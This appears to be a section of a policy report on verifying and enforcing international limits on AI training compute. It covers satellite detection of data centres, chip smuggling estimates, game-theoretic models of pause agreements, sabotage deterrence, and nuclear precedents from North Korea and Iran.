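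Safety is harder still to test, because it depends on what a model does in situations that nobody has thought to try. Random sampling works for a training record because inspectors have a complete list of its segments, but they have no list of everything a model might encounter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 300 random conversations would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the problem, but the problem would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations with users.

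Measuring compute avoids these difficulties, but it can't show that the limit is set at the right level. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a model used less compute than the limit allowed without learning whether it was safe. An agreement could therefore limit compute and also require tests of the largest permitted models. Finding a forbidden ability would be strong evidence against a model, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the model had no such ability.

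## The limits of detecting undeclared computing

These checks work only on data centres that inspectors know about. In Iraq, inspectors watched the declared nuclear sites while the government built others in secret, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way. A hidden group of chips leaves no radioactive particles, so searchers have to rely on the size of the site, its electricity use and the people who know about it.

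### Monitoring, supply and search

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of limits on AI chips into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

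If inspectors can't tell what a data centre of any size is doing, someone can switch off its power as a last resort. Monitoring still works once smaller groups of chips become dangerous, but it gets more expensive because more sites need inspectors.

Control over new chips depends on the small number of companies that make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory becomes more plausible once fewer or simpler chips are enough to break the rules. But the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so hidden data centres would become a problem first.

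Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because these look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to check. If governments control all new chips, inspectors need to search only for those that a state already had when it joined the agreement. Even so, two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared contain no measures for finding those chips.

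Their ranking seems right as far as the technology goes, but it leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty. A government that refused to let anyone switch off its data centres would defeat the monitoring at any scale.

### How much computing outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.4 million to other owners.

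Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its analysts start from the chip makers' sales and divide them among buyers using company accounts, industry estimates and news reports. They did not follow individual chips, so "traced" is too strong a word. The figures also seem to count H100-equivalents instead of physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats a million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total. On this measure, a chip that performs twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two.

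Most of the 3.4 million probably have legitimate owners, such as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips without a known owner, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very rough, because in April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" owners, about as many as the whole remainder.

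Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of the chips. That share apparently dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026, coverage had grown to 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports and permits, and by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images.

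Coverage tripled in about a year because Epoch AI catalogued more sites, so the remaining 54% should not be treated as hidden. The database omits most data centres that opened before 2024 and many smaller ones. It includes some in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images. This is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site in a rival country, though Huawei also published information that helped them.

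### How small a site satellites can find

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s. Below that, detection quickly gets worse, mainly because smaller sites' cooling equipment is more ordinary.

| H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
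| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column are worldwide estimates from 2023 and cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. They probably miss some sites in China. Electricity records could help searchers narrow the list, but factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. A data centre that draws 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of similar business customers.

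The 10-megawatt figure depends on one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four sites are too few to establish it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

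Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a set of images. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million large buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Epoch AI notes that some big commercial data centres lack the visible features its researchers look for, though it expects such data centres to become rarer. The 10-megawatt figure is also based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

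Whether this is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals, one with a limit of 10^25 and two with 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit with its chips running at half their top speed.

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
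|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Satellites would be fairly useful for enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape detection would need years to reach it. They would be almost useless on their own for enforcing MIRI's limit, which a site with 1,000 chips could pass within a month. But the higher limit would let companies openly train much more capable models.

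### Better algorithms shrink the target

The compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Suppose a task needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it needs 100,000/*r*^*t* chips. The requirement reaches 10,000 chips when *r*^*t* = 10, after log 10 / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 | From 100,000 chips to 1,000 |
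|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If the computing needed for a given AI project falls threefold each year, a project that satellites would easily find today could fit into a 10-megawatt site, at the edge of detection, in about two years. Better chips shorten that time further because they let a site with the same power supply do more work.

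Nobody knows how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's ability with less training compute. It warns that a careless use of this method could take a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart, assume the same saving every month, and arrive at an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year.

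The fall in the compute needed may also not be mainly a matter of time. An earlier estimate put it at 2.83-fold a year, a halving every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from the growing size of training runs, because some methods save proportionally more compute at large scale. If so, a small hidden project would benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest, and a cap on large training runs might slow the progress that threatens to make the cap obsolete. Treaty drafters would need more evidence before relying on this.

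A treaty could lower its limit as the computing needed to train a given ability falls. If that amount fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. If it fell sixfold each year, the same reduction would take less than four years. Each time the limit was lowered, more companies and universities would come under the rules, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites. *The Closing Window* describes a possible end point at which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

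### What chip counts miss

MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as hardware, because better algorithms begin as ideas. But a new training method may be simple enough to describe in a short paper or for one researcher to remember, and once it is public, any group with chips can use it.

If developers learn to distribute training across distant sites with little loss of speed, several sites that each look harmless could do the work of a large one. An agreement would then have to limit the total compute that an organisation controls, which would require much better information about who owns which hardware.

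A model can also improve after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to methods that get better results by using more compute at inference. A model trained within the limit may therefore become more capable than the negotiators expected. MIRI's draft separately limits further training to 10^23 operations, but that wouldn't cover improvements from giving the model better tools or more time to work on a problem.

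Counting chips does not detect copied models. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful model needs only enough chips to run it, so limits on training offer little protection if the best existing models are poorly guarded.

### Smuggling as evidence of leakage

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well governments control hardware in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

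To reach this estimate, Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total, and most of the allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. After allowing for false allegations and failed deliveries, it arrived at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

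The other method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, and gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved activity. The 25% detection rate, for instance, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are in the same broad range. CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, which is probably the source of the figure Tavenner cites. Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the three estimates support one another less than they seem to.

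The cases researchers can document individually are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

These figures count against Koopmanschap and Barten's view that governments could keep new chips under control, although the complete tracking system they have in mind doesn't exist yet. If someone brought together just 1% of the smuggled chips and ran them at half their top speed, they could pass MIRI's limit in about three and a half days. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, since reselling them is legal in China and many buyers may use them openly.

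A treaty might prevent smuggling better than the American export controls do, because the American and Chinese governments would both have promised to enforce it. The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce rules that the United States designed to hold China back. But a treaty must also guard against cheating by a government, which could do much more than a network of smugglers.

### Informants, trade records and intelligence

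Trade and financial records can provide evidence regardless of what a building looks like. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments could watch for unusual imports of chips and ask banks to report large purchases of AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But Epoch AI published this in September 2026, which would have been too late to stop a training run that took a few months.

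People who work at a hidden site know things that satellites can't detect. Governments could legally protect workers who report what they know, as California does for some AI staff, and could also pay them. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million in 2016 after three people revealed that the bank had misused customers' money, and the regulator later awarded them $83 million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also recommends regular interviews in person, so that employees don't have to find a safe way of contacting inspectors themselves.

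The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly reliance on informants can fail. The programme had a huge staff, yet about 17 years passed between the ban on such weapons and the defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists. A dictatorship can threaten informants' families, and no reward from a foreign regulator makes up for that. A secret AI project would also need far fewer people, so there would be fewer potential informants.

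Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit spies and combine clues from many sources. Outsiders don't know how small a site these agencies could find, so public research may underestimate what governments can detect. An agency that finds a site may still keep quiet, because revealing how it did so could expose a spy or a method, and other governments may not believe an accusation without proof.

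Different detection methods tend to miss the same sites, because a smaller site uses less power and needs fewer chips and staff. Combining methods therefore helps less than it would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, three methods that each have a 40% chance of finding a site would together have a 78% chance. Combining methods should work best against large violations, which are already the easiest to find.

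### Catching large violations in time

Defenders of an agreement can reply that it doesn't need to catch everything, as long as the warning comes before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage. The warning has to come within the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. An inspector could miss a small site for a month and still find it in time.

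This reply is fairly strong at present. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would have about 0.05% of the world's AI compute. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take the site about eight months, not counting the experiments researchers need to do first. If all detection methods together had a 20% chance of finding the site each month, they would have an 83% chance of finding it before the run finished. The Plan A team is more optimistic, and expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

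Better algorithms weaken the reply in two ways. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, then after two years the same site could produce an equally capable model in about 26 days instead of eight months. With the same 20% monthly chance of detection, the authorities would have only about a 17% chance of finding the site before the model was finished. A hidden stock of chips that receives no new supplies will also shrink as chips wear out, but if a tenth failed each year while the compute needed fell threefold, the project would still become 2.7 times as capable annually.

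The response window therefore depends at least as much on the pace of research as on inspectors' skill. If restrictions on research slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take almost five and a half years, instead of two, for the time needed for the secret run to fall to 26 days. Governments could use those years to improve their detection methods or to make powerful AI safer. Without such a slowdown, they would have less and less time to find sites that keep getting smaller.

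## What happens after a violation is found

Finding a secret data centre in time is useful only if somebody acts on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the same argument about arms control in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", having developed it in a 1960 study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé thought that a government planning to cheat would also consider how its rivals could respond. If it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even a high chance of detection would not stop it.

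*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the reactions that Iklé considered. Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious violators than against bold ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because they would often disrupt the injured country's other plans. He had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. That left military measures. The injured country could restore the earlier balance, for example by resuming its own tests, but then the violator would be no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country would have to go further and arm until the violator regretted it. This would mean higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race, so a rival might doubt that the country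 would do it.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks a similar question about AI. He imagines that two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause frontier AI development for three years while continuing their safety research. He calculates how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly continued development.

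In his main example the answer is 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's discoveries, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn. Suppose the follower is 30 units behind and advances 5 units a month, 1 through its own work and 4 through copying. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it adds only 2 units a month once the gap has shrunk to 15, and almost nothing near the end. If the follower's own research adds *a* units a month and copying closes a share δ of the gap *G*, the catch-up time is

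ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ.

With *a* = 1, *G* = 30 and δ = 4/30, this comes to about 12 months.

Gan took the 6-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and worked out how much copying would be consistent with them. In his full model, copying initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share, and the catch-up time depends heavily on it. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

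### The temptation to cheat

Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the strategic future. The countries share control equally unless one achieves a breakout, a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The table shows one country's total in each case.

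| Outcome for this country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since 3.2 beats 2.5 and 1.0 beats 0.6. Without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0.

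Suppose monitoring reveals a breakout before the cheat has caught up. The other country can restart its own programme, which leads to the race and a payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting for a payoff of 0.6. It will restart, so the cheat should take the threat seriously. The cheat then gets 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when *q* is about 32%.

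Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection. But with a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. Deterrence also depends on both governments estimating the odds and the stakes roughly as Gan does. A leader who is overconfident about hiding a project, or who cares more about dominating the rival, would still cheat.

Restarting is what Iklé called a restorative measure, and he doubted that such measures would deter cheating. Restarting does deter it in Gan's example, because mutual restraint is worth 1.5 units more than racing and a cheat who is caught loses that gain. If sanctions also took 1 unit from the cheat, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 22%.

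### Paying for monitoring as compute grows

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month it would expose a cheat. The chance of exposing one within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). When the window is 12 months, a 32% chance requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months. Gan assumes that each unit of *m* costs each country 27, so this much monitoring costs each of them 0.86. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so both will accept this cost. They would not accept the cost of holding a cheat's chance of success down to 10%, which would take six times as much monitoring and cost each of them about 5.2.

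The two countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A later breakout starts from the same level of AI but with more computing power, so the follower catches up sooner. Inspectors then have less time to find the breakout, so the same chance of detection costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Below the 1.5 gained by cooperating? |
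|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear the cost. The leader may be as far ahead as on the first day, so a government that watches only the gap between the two countries' models would miss the problem.

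If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the three-year pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. The last workable date also depends on how quickly a country can restart its programme. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

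Negotiators could also make the agreement last longer. If the follower had to match the leader's safety research, the agreement would become more valuable to both sides and could last until month 25.5. A limit on new data centres would act more directly, because growth in compute shortens the window. Plan A would need measures like these because its pause is meant to last five years.

These dates are illustrative, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and control. He assumes that every alarm is genuine, but a false alarm could restart the race needlessly. He also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive defeat. In his example, a leader that waited until the pause expired would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

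The model also leaves out the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Suppose that each country loses 0.5 by opening its data centres, whether or not it complies. Only 1.0 then remains to cover monitoring, and the agreement fails just before month 6.

### Resuming development, sanctions and shutdowns

Resuming development is the quickest response because a government needs nobody's permission. But the more dangerous a government thinks the race is, the less believable its threat to resume. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 40%. If it were above 53%, a country that discovered a breakout would do better to let its rival win.

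Gan finds this problem when he uses the risks from his main scenario, where a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement then works only until month 10.4. Governments that expected such a dangerous race would need another way to respond from the beginning.

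They could cut off the violator's trade or its supply of chips. Chip sanctions should be easier to organise than general ones, because few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. But they don't affect chips that are already running. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity throughout the pause would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Sanctions that began only after a violation would achieve less. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so better security at AI companies may help more than an embargo.

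Sanctions also need support from other countries. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. More governments would probably care about a secret AI project if they believed it could endanger everyone, but they would still have to believe the accusation. Some of America's allies stopped trusting its evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts adds that governments sometimes find it convenient to dispute the evidence, because accepting it would oblige them to act.

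Governments could also build the response into the hardware. Finke describes proposals in which members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt it by withholding a key. This could work within days and wouldn't require a vote. But it would also let one government shut down another's hospitals and businesses over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel, and it wouldn't affect a hidden site full of chips without such locks. Finke assumes the keys will not exist, and without them he expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

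### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that can begin without a treaty. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence rather than let the rival gain the power to dominate it. The sabotage would start covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bombing data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to race. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack, MAIM would stop a project before it was finished.

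In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, start with mild measures and add inspections over time. The threat of attack could then help enforce a formal agreement.

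Many critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, treats that clear red line as one reason nuclear deterrence works. But a country could approach superintelligence by adding a few chips each month. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds the condition that rivals must be able to spot a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it before more capable systems follow. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that once AI systems take over AI research, there may be only days or weeks left.

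Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is itself a usable red line, and that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has tested that threat. But a cyberattack that takes down a power grid is a single dramatic act, whereas companies automate their research gradually, so one government might cross the line without realising it while the other thought the violation was obvious.

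The threat may also be too weak. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that stops voluntarily, so it may as well try. Iklé made the same objection to restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Those are real drawbacks, but the protection might work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

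Rehman and colleagues also worry that governments will attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the same fears without MAIM. They are right that the danger predates MAIM, but they also want attacks on AI projects to become more acceptable, and a government that has prepared such an attack may find it easier to order one on weak evidence.

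Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage the American project enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step seems plausible.

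Delaney also argues that someone who wants MAIM to work should want data centres in remote places and oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without killing many people. But weaker security also helps a follower steal the leader's methods. In Gan's model, such theft shortens the response window, so weakening security to make sabotage easier would also leave less time to carry it out.

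Other analysts propose making countries less vulnerable instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. A country that can survive coming second in the AI race has less reason to attack. Resilience would offer much less protection against an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

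### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times, and American satellites photographed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The inspectors asked to visit these sites in February 1993. The following month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

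Inspectors detected the discrepancy quickly and accurately, but the response was slow. In May 1993 the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. A year later the United States was pressing for sanctions and had drawn up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, although a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. In October 1994, about two years after the inspectors noticed the discrepancy, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions much of the credit, but the credit belongs mainly to the threat of sanctions, since the Security Council never imposed any.

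The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but that didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb.

The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and three years and nine months after its withdrawal. China, North Korea's main trading partner, had been reluctant to put much pressure on it. Later sanctions cut off most of North Korea's legal exports, but it tested five more bombs. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, so enforcement weakened much as Iklé had predicted. No country bombed Yongbyon, and an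 attack became far more dangerous once North Korea had nuclear weapons.

### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006. Iran kept installing centrifuges as the sanctions tightened, and had about 19,000 by 2013.

It did so despite sabotage of the kind that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. None of this started a war, which supports the view that covert attacks can stay limited. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. A delay of several months could matter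 much more in AI, where the leading countries are roughly that far apart.

Sanctions achieved more when the other governments offered to lift them. Under a deal signed in 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up almost all of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb. They had designed the limits to leave that much time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By 2024, American officials estimated that Iran would need only one or two weeks, because it had more enriched uranium and much better centrifuges.

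The Iran nuclear deal had an unusually strong enforcement clause. Any remaining member could bring back the United Nations' earlier sanctions after 30 days, and no country could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. They had waited six years after Iran's first breaches because they still hoped to save the deal. An AI treaty could copy this clause, but would probably also need a deadline for using it.

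By then Israel and the United States had used force. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. When a ceasefire began in April, the governments were still arguing about what to do with the uranium.

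North Korea agreed to its freeze about two years after the inspectors noticed the discrepancy, and the first sanctions on Iran took more than four years. Both responses took longer than the 12 months that Gan allows at the start of a pause, which fall to 5.7 months after two years. Members of an AI agreement would need to settle their response in advance and be ready to carry it out within weeks.

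Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that a government will use force to stop a rival from gaining a decisive weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and little ability to strike the American mainland. China has nuclear weapons and can strike the mainland, so American leaders would have to be as cautious as they have been with North Korea since it got the bomb. Chinese leaders would have the same reason to hesitate before attacking the United States. Bombing a data centre might also leave a problem like Iran's missing uranium, since somebody could already have copied the model's weights elsewhere.
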